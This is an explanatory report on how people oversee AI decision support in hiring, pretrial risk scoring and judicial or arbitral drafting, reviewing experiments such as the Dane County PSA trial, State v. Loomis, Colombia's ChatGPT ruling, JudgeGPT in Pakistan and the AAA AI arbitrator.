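In all of these experiments, people could see the applicants the AI did not recommend, but recruiters given a real shortlist often can't. Suppose ten women and ten men, all equally strong, apply for a job, and the software shortlists eight of the men and two of the women. If the recruiter is fair and equally likely to choose anyone on the shortlist, the chance that a woman gets the job is 20 per cent, although half the applicants were women.

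If the recruiter suspects a problem and makes herself twice as likely to choose each woman as each man, the chance that she chooses a woman rises only to a third. If the software had listed ten men, she could not have chosen a woman from the list at all. An auditor who examined only her decisions would find her fair because she treated everyone on the list alike, but the eight missing women are among the 190 applicants she never looked at.

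A recruiter could open the files of applicants who fall below an AI platform's threshold, but she probably won't. In the larger of the two experiments on AI interview reports, Aka and colleagues received 34,493 applications for a single advertised position. They say that some filtering by rule of thumb is unavoidable at that scale, and that recruiters could concentrate on applicants who had completed the AI interview and passed the platform's threshold. The threshold can thus reject thousands of people, even though nobody designed it to make that decision and the recruiter still has full authority to decide on every applicant.

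*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a different approach at the Danish firm Jobindex, where recruiters analyse the job advertisement, assess the algorithm's suggestions, add candidates from their own searches and are responsible for the final list of people to contact. A recruiter who worked this way might find some of the eight missing women. But searching takes time, and many employers bought the software to save time.

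### Would better pay, design or training help?

In defence of human review, most of these people worked under poor conditions for it. Wilson's participants had four minutes and were paid a flat fee. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had at most $20 at stake over 32 applications, or about 60 cents per application. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but he did not test this.

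*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, addresses part of the objection. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, all of them real people. The human resources staff earned more if the person they picked had done more sums in five minutes, and the bankers earned more if the person they picked had repaid more of a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men.

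The researchers explained how each AI weighed every characteristic, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed it as readily as the fair one, so their review did not stop its bias. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians.

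The pay may even have made things worse. The generic hiring model was more accurate than the other, at 91 per cent against 85, so someone paid for picking good performers had no financial reason to reject it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. That seems reasonable, since a recruiter told only to use her judgement still doesn't know when it is better than the software's.

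Chen and colleagues' experiment varied whether participants saw the AI's reasoning on the screen. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's, earned money for each correct answer, and knew which information the AI lacked. Despite these precautions, those who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, and the gain from their private knowledge shrank from 18 points to 16 with a short explanation and 15 with a long one. The loss is small, but it counts against the popular idea that an AI is easier to supervise when it explains itself. A screen with the question "What do you know about this applicant that the AI doesn't?" might work better, and Chen and colleagues propose testing something similar.

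There is less evidence about training. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed it was biased, so teaching recruiters what to look for might help. But Wilson's sceptical participants resisted only the bias they would have expected, and the doctors in the trial cited by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy followed subtly wrong advice despite training in AI literacy. A few hours of training may not outweigh the daily experience of seeing recommendations that are usually fine.

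Regular feedback could help more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers how their hires turned out, or tying pay more closely to the results. A recruiter who learned whether the people she hired against the software's recommendation usually did well or left within two months could adjust how often she overrode it. She still wouldn't know how the people she turned down would have done. To find out, an employer would have to hire some applicants whom both the software and the recruiter had rejected, and few employers would agree to that.

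## Judges who are given risk scores

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial get even less feedback than employers do, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This makes it hard to tell whether a risk score helps a judge. Much of the research on risk scores covers only whether they are accurate or biased, not how judges use them.

### The Public Safety Assessment

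The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. A foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid researchers to develop it. It is a simple formula with nine inputs, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists:

- the defendant's age
- whether the current charge is for a violent offence
- whether he already had another charge pending
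- earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes (three inputs)
- court dates missed in the past two years, and before that (two inputs)
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

The formula does not use race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. If the man arrested for burglary in the opening example was already awaiting trial for something else, that counts towards all three results. A court date he missed last year, for whatever reason, counts towards the two scores but not the violence flag.

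PSA scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that these rules never recommend detention or money bail, and that reports express the scores as a likelihood of success. Dane County, Wisconsin, had rules that did recommend money bail, so judges in different courts that use the PSA may be getting quite different advice.

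The judge is free to ignore the advice, and may also hear from the lawyers, read the police report and learn what the victim wants. This is decision support by the definition used here, at least in theory.

### The trial in Dane County

At a defendant's first hearing in Dane County, the judge mainly chooses between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant given a signature bond promises to come back and pays nothing, while one given cash bail must deposit money before he can go home. Researchers arranged for the judge to see the PSA scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, this was the first field experiment of its kind.

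Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 first arrests from the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They count two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, for example by being arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The overall error is

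error = share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives,

where *w* is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. If *w* is 1, the two count equally and the error is simply the share of wrong decisions.

The records show every false negative, because those people were released on a signed promise and then did something wrong. They don't show false positives, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which cases get an outcome, or "label".

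Randomisation let the researchers measure how much the score changed the judge's errors without knowing how many errors the judge made in total. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 defendants' cases alone and another 1,000 with the score. Because defendants are assigned at random, about the same number in each group, *N*, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*. If the judge alone gives signature bonds to 560 of these people, the number who get cash bail unnecessarily is *N* − 560. If the judge with the score gives signature bonds to 580 of them, it is *N* − 580. The score has then prevented 20 unnecessary cash bails, whatever *N* is.

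A judge made the decision in every case in the trial, but the researchers knew what the score would have recommended. When the two agreed, both were right or both were wrong. When the score recommended cash and the judge chose a signature bond, the records show whether the defendant got into trouble. When the judge required cash and the score would not have, the researchers could not know what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. They therefore assumed first that all of these defendants would have got into trouble and then that none would, which put limits on how much better or worse the score would have done than the judge.

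### What the score changed

The 2024 version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, gives the number of cases in which the judge and the score agreed. As percentages:

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge had not seen the score | Judge had seen the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
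| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In Dane County, seeing the PSA score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation from about 70 to 75.5 per cent. In the English therapy trial, seeing the recommendation raised agreement from 63 to 90 per cent. So there is little sign of automation bias in Dane County, and the judge was free in practice to disagree. When shown the score, the judge required cash bail more often if the PSA recommended it and less often if it didn't. These shifts cancelled out, so about a quarter of defendants got cash bail whether or not the judge saw the score.

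The changes did not detectably improve the decisions. The share of wrong decisions stayed about the same, and neither false positives nor false negatives changed significantly. The judge was also no better at knowing when to override the recommendation.

The score alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily in considerably more cases than the judge did, especially among non-white defendants, without significantly reducing mistaken releases. With new arrests as the outcome, the evidence clearly favours the judge over the score if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, it is unclear which is better. The evidence did not favour the score alone at any ratio the researchers tested, from 0.01 to 100.

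This is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge required it in 25 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If the aim is to predict violent crime, and requiring cash unnecessarily counts as much as failing to require it from someone who goes on to be violent, anyone who requires cash more often will nearly always look worse, and a judge who released everybody would look excellent. Dane County's officials chose the score at which the PSA recommended cash, so the trial tested their choice as well as the formula's ability to predict. The data are also interim, covering about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

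The researchers looked for cases in which the judge should see the score. Their best rule was to show it only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. Compared with never showing it, this would reduce wrong decisions by about one in a hundred.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant, told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of release, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. It was harsher than the judge in every group they examined, and as with the PSA, its mistaken releases did not differ significantly from the judge's. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models. The instructions also did not tell it how often people released in Dane County get into trouble, and a person who didn't know that rate might be too harsh as well.

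### The same score in front of stricter judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. There the judge makes the first decision about release without a hearing, and does not see or hear the defendant or a lawyer. She logs into a computer system and reads the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, any criminal record she looks up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

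In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of defendants. Judges who hadn't seen the score released 18 per cent this way, and those who had seen it released 24 per cent. The PSA's recommendations were therefore more lenient than the Utah judges' decisions, but harsher than those of the judge in Dane County. Whether a risk score is lenient depends on the judge using it and the local rules.

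Utah also shows that keeping a human in the loop does not necessarily bring empathy to a decision. Judges there read a police officer's summary on a screen. The risk score made them somewhat less severe, though they may have felt no differently about the defendants.

Whether the score made the Utah decisions better depends on what one thinks cash bail costs. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to its harm, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. They also point out a limitation of any ordinary risk score, which predicts what a defendant will do if released but not whether cash bail would change it. They sort defendants into four types:

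- **Safe**: would not be arrested again under either decision.
- **Preventable**: would be arrested again only if released without cash bail.
- **Backlash**: would be arrested again only if the judge required cash, perhaps because he lost his job in jail.
- **Hopeless**: would be arrested again either way.

A risk score treats the second and fourth types alike, since both would get into trouble if released without cash bail, but cash bail prevents a crime only in the second. It also treats the first and third alike. A score that predicted which of the four types a defendant is would be more useful, but Imai and colleagues propose a way to evaluate decisions and have not built such a score. It would also be harder to check, because each defendant is either released without cash bail or not, and seeing what he does in one case isn't enough to identify his type.

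### Virginia, Kentucky and the uses of discretion

Before these trials, economists could only study places that had already adopted risk scores. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022). In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges a score for people convicted of non-violent crimes, to identify those who could safely stay out of prison. Judges responded by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no convincing evidence that reoffending fell or that the state imprisoned fewer people.

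Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the formula gave young people high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think an eighteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old. These overrides were mistakes as predictions, but they are quite defensible as sentencing decisions, since a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. Their attention to blame is probably the best example in this research of judges adding something that the formula could not. The same discretion may also have done harm, because the gap between sentences for Black and white defendants grew in the courts that seemed to use the score most.

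A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, which judges could override. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their habits more after the law. Both patterns widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Judges may have had good reasons for some of these overrides that the records don't show, but it is hard to think of reasons that would explain the whole pattern.

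Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it by comparing cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research, stresses that this happened even when the prediction was unchanged, so the judges were not simply learning more about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases a man who then commits a robbery, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release him.

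*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, then went back to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have protected the judges more than the public. This counts a little against the view that judges are trustworthy because they have something at stake.

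### Judges whose overrides help

The most thorough study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined bail decisions in a large city on the American east coast that had used an algorithm for years. Judges there often overrode the algorithm's recommendations, both to release people it rated as risky and to detain people it rated as safe.

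To separate how well each judge predicted misconduct from how strict she was, the researchers compared her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released, which is the selective-labels problem again. But the city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so defendants whom a strict judge detained resembled others whom a lenient judge released. The researchers used the behaviour of the released defendants to estimate what the detained ones would have done.

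On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

This result is mostly compatible with the one from Dane County, where the score alone did no better than the judge and in some ways did worse. The Dane County score did poorly largely because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness from the comparison. A formula can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still give worse advice if officials set the threshold for cash bail too low, in which case the sensible response would be to change the threshold. The skill of the Dane County judges may also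 explain part of the difference, since judges in the eastern city varied so much.

The successful judges were similar to the others in experience, age, politics and other personal characteristics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The less successful judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

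In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances. The others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The successful judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail. Judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, and their habits were not randomly assigned, so these results don't show that a course on mental health would improve a poor judge's decisions.

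Still, this is some of the best evidence for a modest case for empathy. A judge who learns that a man missed court because he was drinking, and orders treatment, seems to be using cognitive empathy to understand something that nine facts from his record don't show. The emotional reaction to somebody else's violent crime counts against empathy, much as Bloom would expect. And if only one judge in ten uses discretion well, a defendant would be unwise to trust a judge just because she has discretion, without knowing whether she is one of those who use it well.

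### A score that nobody in court can inspect

The PSA's formula is public, so a defendant's lawyer can add up the points and object if the court has counted a conviction that wasn't his. The formulas for some other scores are trade secrets. The best-known American ruling on secret formulas is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk on every measure. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company would not reveal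 how it calculated them. He also argued that the scores were based on the behaviour of a group instead of his own, and that they took his gender into account.

The court upheld his sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the program, even though he could not see how the program weighed them. But it limited what judges may do with such a score:

1. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long.
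2. It may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community under supervision.
3. They must give other reasons that support the sentence without it.

Reports with COMPAS scores must also include written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have found the program may rate minority offenders as too risky, and that nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.

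These limits are hard to enforce. A judge can satisfy the third by writing down reasons that would have justified the sentence without the score, even if the score tipped the decision. In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be true, but neither Loomis nor the judge could test it. The experiments on recruiters suggest that people are not very good at noticing how much a recommendation has influenced them. The warnings are also of limited use, because a judge who knows that scores may be too high for some defendants still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high. To correct it, she would need to know which factors went into the score and how much each one counted.

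### Distrust of a judge's feelings, and of a machine without any

Members of the public disagree about what they want from a court that uses risk scores. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people recruited online to rate two imaginary decisions, one about a meal plan and one about a prison sentence. They randomly varied seven features of the decisions, including whether the AI decided alone or advised a human who decided.

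On a four-point scale, people rated the trustworthiness of decisions by a human with AI advice at 2.3 and decisions by AI alone at 2.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other features mattered more. People rated an AI at 2.4 if they could examine its reasoning and 2.1 if they couldn't. Information about how the developers had trained and tested the AI raised the rating from 2.0 to 2.4. On this evidence, Loomis's complaint about secrecy would seem serious to more people than a complaint that a machine was involved.

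The written comments suggest that the average hides a disagreement. One participant distrusted sentencing by AI because it "lacks empathy and intuition". Another thought a machine would be fairer than a judge "who might choose severe or lenient sentencing based on their feelings". Nobody mentioned empathy when the decision was about a meal plan. Ashoori and Weisz did not count how many participants held each view, and people who were paid $1.25 to imagine a trial may feel differently in a real one. They also answered in 2019, before most people had talked to a chatbot. The way researchers ask the question probably matters too, since the job seekers in Wang's experiment, who had to choose between two systems, preferred a human decision by a wide margin.

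A few comments came from people who had read that a judge would make the final decision with advice from AI, an arrangement meant to reassure them. One still thought the process untrustworthy because AI has no empathy, and wanted the AI removed altogether. Another expected a fair sentence "based on the AI" but was uneasy about having no way to appeal to the judge for leniency. The judge in the description had full authority to be lenient, which this participant apparently disregarded.

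## Language models in judges' and arbitrators' decisions

In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, put four questions to ChatGPT and copied them into a ruling along with the answers. In the case, a single mother living in extreme poverty wanted her health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's therapy and to pay for his transport. She won, the insurer appealed, and Padilla upheld the decision. ChatGPT gave him legal arguments he could use in his own reasoning, whereas a risk score gives a judge a number to consider.

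La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* quotes Padilla telling a radio station that such tools should help judges draft texts, not replace them. His questions to ChatGPT were rather leading, and it more or less agreed every time. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant claims like this one, whether the fees are a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably.

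### What the Constitutional Court allowed

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case because it was unsure whether Judge Padilla or ChatGPT had decided it. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024) held that Padilla had. In his ruling, he first set out his position, the relevant law and an earlier case, then applied them to the boy, and only then turned to ChatGPT to "extend the arguments". He also testified that he had made up his mind before consulting it. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because a judge can write up his reasoning in a different order from the one he followed in deciding.

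The court allows judges to use AI for administrative work, finding earlier cases, and correcting or summarising texts under supervision. They may not let AI interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, supply the reasoning or make the decision. If an AI decides a case without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid. Judges may ask a general chatbot what the law says, but not how to resolve a case, so Padilla's question about whether courts should grant such claims would break the rule.

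A judge who uses AI in a decision also takes on several duties, which the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the body that administers Colombia's courts, summarises for judges:

- **Disclosure**: tell the parties, explain how the tool works and why it was needed, and show where its output appears in the ruling.
- **Checking**: know the tool's risks, verify what it produces, and report any inconsistencies in the ruling.
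- **Privacy**: protect the personal data of the people in the case.

Padilla had kept the boy's details out of ChatGPT, but he fell short on the other two duties. He printed the questions and answers, which was not enough disclosure, and some of the information was not entirely accurate. ChatGPT was right about the exemption from fees but seems to have cited the wrong authority for it. It cited a law of 2015, whereas the Constitutional Court relied on laws of 2011 and 2013 and a decree of 2022.

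The Constitutional Court also corrected a mistake unrelated to AI. The lower courts had ordered the insurer to pay for the boy's trips to therapy but not to specialists and diagnostic tests, so the Constitutional Court extended the order to cover those trips. None of Padilla's four questions mentioned transport. A chatbot can improve the reasons for a decision without helping the judge notice an omission like this one.

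The court admitted that checking a general chatbot's answers could take longer than working without it. Because disclosing chatbot use adds work, busy judges have an incentive not to disclose it.

### Guidance in England and Wales, and an error in Mississippi

Judges in England and Wales have more freedom not to disclose their use of AI. The senior judiciary first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. The senior judiciary considers AI potentially useful for summarising text and administrative tasks, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges must keep confidential information out of public chatbots, and they are personally responsible for everything they issue in their names. But they do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that AI summarised the evidence.

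The English approach treats AI much like any other source of help, while the Colombian approach gives the parties a chance to challenge the AI's output. The Colombian approach seems better suited to a tool that can generate citations to sources that don't exist. But disclosing the use of AI helps only if somebody reads the ruling closely, and a mother without a lawyer may not know which law the judge should have cited.

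In July 2025 the American federal judge Henry Wingate issued an order blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that the law does not contain. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order. He later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original order, and that the court had released the draft before its usual checks. TechYes' *Ai judges arbitration* (2026) mentions at least two federal judges who had to apologise in 2025 and adopt new policies.

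Ordinary checking would have caught errors like these, because anyone can look up a list of plaintiffs. If a draft cited real cases and described the facts accurately, it would be much harder to notice that it favoured a result the judge would not have reached alone.

### A judge that ignores sympathy

An experiment on judges gives some idea of how an AI's view of a case might differ from theirs. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically. His personal qualities had no legal bearing on the appeal.

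Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment had also been run with law students, as *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports, so there are three groups to compare:

| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
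| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Law professors had predicted that precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character would. In fact, his character influenced them more, though their written reasons did not mention it. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but then described them as legally irrelevant.

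GPT-4o was arguably the better judge. Whether a man is guilty of a war crime should not depend on how likeable he is, and his victims could reasonably object if it did. The judges' behaviour resembles the favouritism in Batson's experiment, where people moved a sick girl up a waiting list after imagining how she felt.

The other reading is that experienced judges know when following the rules strictly would be unjust, and that GPT-4o lacks this wisdom. Lawyers use the term "equity" for correcting a general rule in an unusual case. Posner has defended something like this reading by pointing to the students. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of his April 2026 lecture, quotes him asking "Would you want law students to be judges?" But judges can be better than students overall without being better in every way they differ, just as an experienced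 surgeon can have bad habits that a student has not yet picked up.

The experiment is a poor test of equity because the researchers chose facts about the defendant that should not have mattered. A better test would use a rule that produces a plainly unjust result when applied literally, such as a parking ban applied to an ambulance. Mercy is also more relevant to sentencing than to whether a conviction was lawful. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o resisted the influence of irrelevant facts, but does not show whether it would take account of a relevant reason for mercy.

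Whether the judges responded to sympathy is also unsettled. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, with only about eight judges per version. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions and only weak evidence that the law did.

Posner and Saran later gave language models a similar problem, in which the court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The models applied the rules consistently and without error, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes. Sympathy does not seem to explain the judges' decisions here, so they are harder to defend as wise mercy. Where the law gives judges a flexible standard, though, some disagreement between them is legitimate.

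Posner's plausible explanation for the models' formalism is that they learn from published opinions, which contain the reasons judges give but may omit what influenced them. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges, but they left it out of their reasons, so a model trained on their opinions could not learn that it had an effect.

Both experiments tested AI alone, so they do not show what happens when a judge reads a model's draft. A draft that applies the law strictly could remind her of a precedent she had neglected out of sympathy. It could also make her less willing to depart from the rule when she has good reason to, because she would have to rewrite the opinion herself.

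### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of an AI assistant for working judges. The researchers built the assistant, a chatbot called JudgeGPT, for Pakistan's trial courts, which have fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the program searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passes the ten most relevant extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

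The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges JudgeGPT and six evening classes on using it, including how to check its citations. Another 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. Judges given the JudgeGPT classes sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those given JudgeGPT and only the general course.

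Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that a district where a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the training resolved 1,848 more cases a year than if none had, equal to 6.3 per cent of the cases an average district resolves. Appeals did not increase as a share of resolved cases.

This result is less certain than one would expect from a trial of this size. The court records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not compare the three groups directly. Instead, they compared districts with more and fewer trained judges before and after March 2024, when the first classes began. They had only one year of data after that date. Judges also volunteered for the programme, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found little sign of this in earlier years.

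The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 per cent on their own, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. That is about 36 extra cases a month for a judge who decides 115, the trial's average. But trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week, or fewer than one for every extra case. Something other than JudgeGPT probably accounts for part of the increase, perhaps other chatbots or better ways of working learned in the classes.

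The evidence on quality is moderately reassuring. The researchers had a language model compare opinions each judge had written before and after the training, without labelling which was which. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, against 42 per cent for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices about as often as with each other's. But the judges submitted these opinions as part of the course, so the opinions may not be typical. It will take years to learn how often higher courts overturn the decisions.

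Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and preserve human oversight. In the chat logs, nearly 60 per cent of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the result and wanted help with the text. The remaining fifth asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judging, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little guidance. The logs do not show how many judges adopted the answers, but this last share is large enough to make it doubtful that judges used JudgeGPT only as a research assistant.

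### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs such proceedings, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents without a hearing. Both parties have to agree to use it. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, the written decisions of human arbitrators.

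The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. The AI summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit them.
4. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
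5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if necessary and issues.

Letting the parties correct the summaries is a strength, because a contractor who sees that the AI has missed a delayed delivery can say so before anyone relies on the summary. Few litigants can correct a judge's private notes in this way. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't object to its reasoning until the arbitrator has adopted it.

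The AAA stresses that a human always decides, and its process is decision support by the definition used here. But the arbitrator receives the AI's analysis and proposed answer before writing a decision, whereas Padilla said he had decided before he consulted ChatGPT. An arbitrator who reads all the submissions could still reach an independent view, but the process makes it easy to just check the draft for mistakes.

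There are few results so far. The AAA advertises decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster and savings of at least 35 per cent, but Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, says these figures come from early testing. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AAA's system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. A party that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision, so the slow start does not necessarily reflect distrust of AI.

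In an AAA survey published in September 2026 as *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Experience may have reassured them, but people who distrust AI are also less likely to use it regularly. The survey covered people who work in arbitration, and parties to a dispute, such as a builder waiting to be paid, may feel differently.

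Construction disputes are probably a good place to start using language models in decisions. Unlike a defendant who may go to jail, the parties are usually businesses, they choose the process, and they are unlikely to want an arbitrator who shares their feelings.

### When reviewing a draft stops being judging

Many American judges already have law clerks write the first draft of an opinion, and few people think those judges no longer decide their cases. A judge can ask her clerk why the draft leaves out an argument, and the clerk can usually explain. A language model will also generate an explanation, but Posner warns that the reasons in it may not be what produced the model's answer.

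*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim et al., 2026) uses the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a language model helps to write while the judge keeps final control over the reasoning and remains responsible for the result. A right to edit is not enough to keep that control, because a judge who reads only the AI's summary will not notice what it leaves out. Recruiters who read only an AI's summary have the same problem.

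One safeguard is for the judge to decide before asking AI for a draft. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a judge who turns to AI before reading the record and hearing the arguments may let it shape the analysis and stop thinking critically too soon. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides first in areas of law he knows well. He also helped to survey 112 federal judges, more than 60 per cent of whom had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once.

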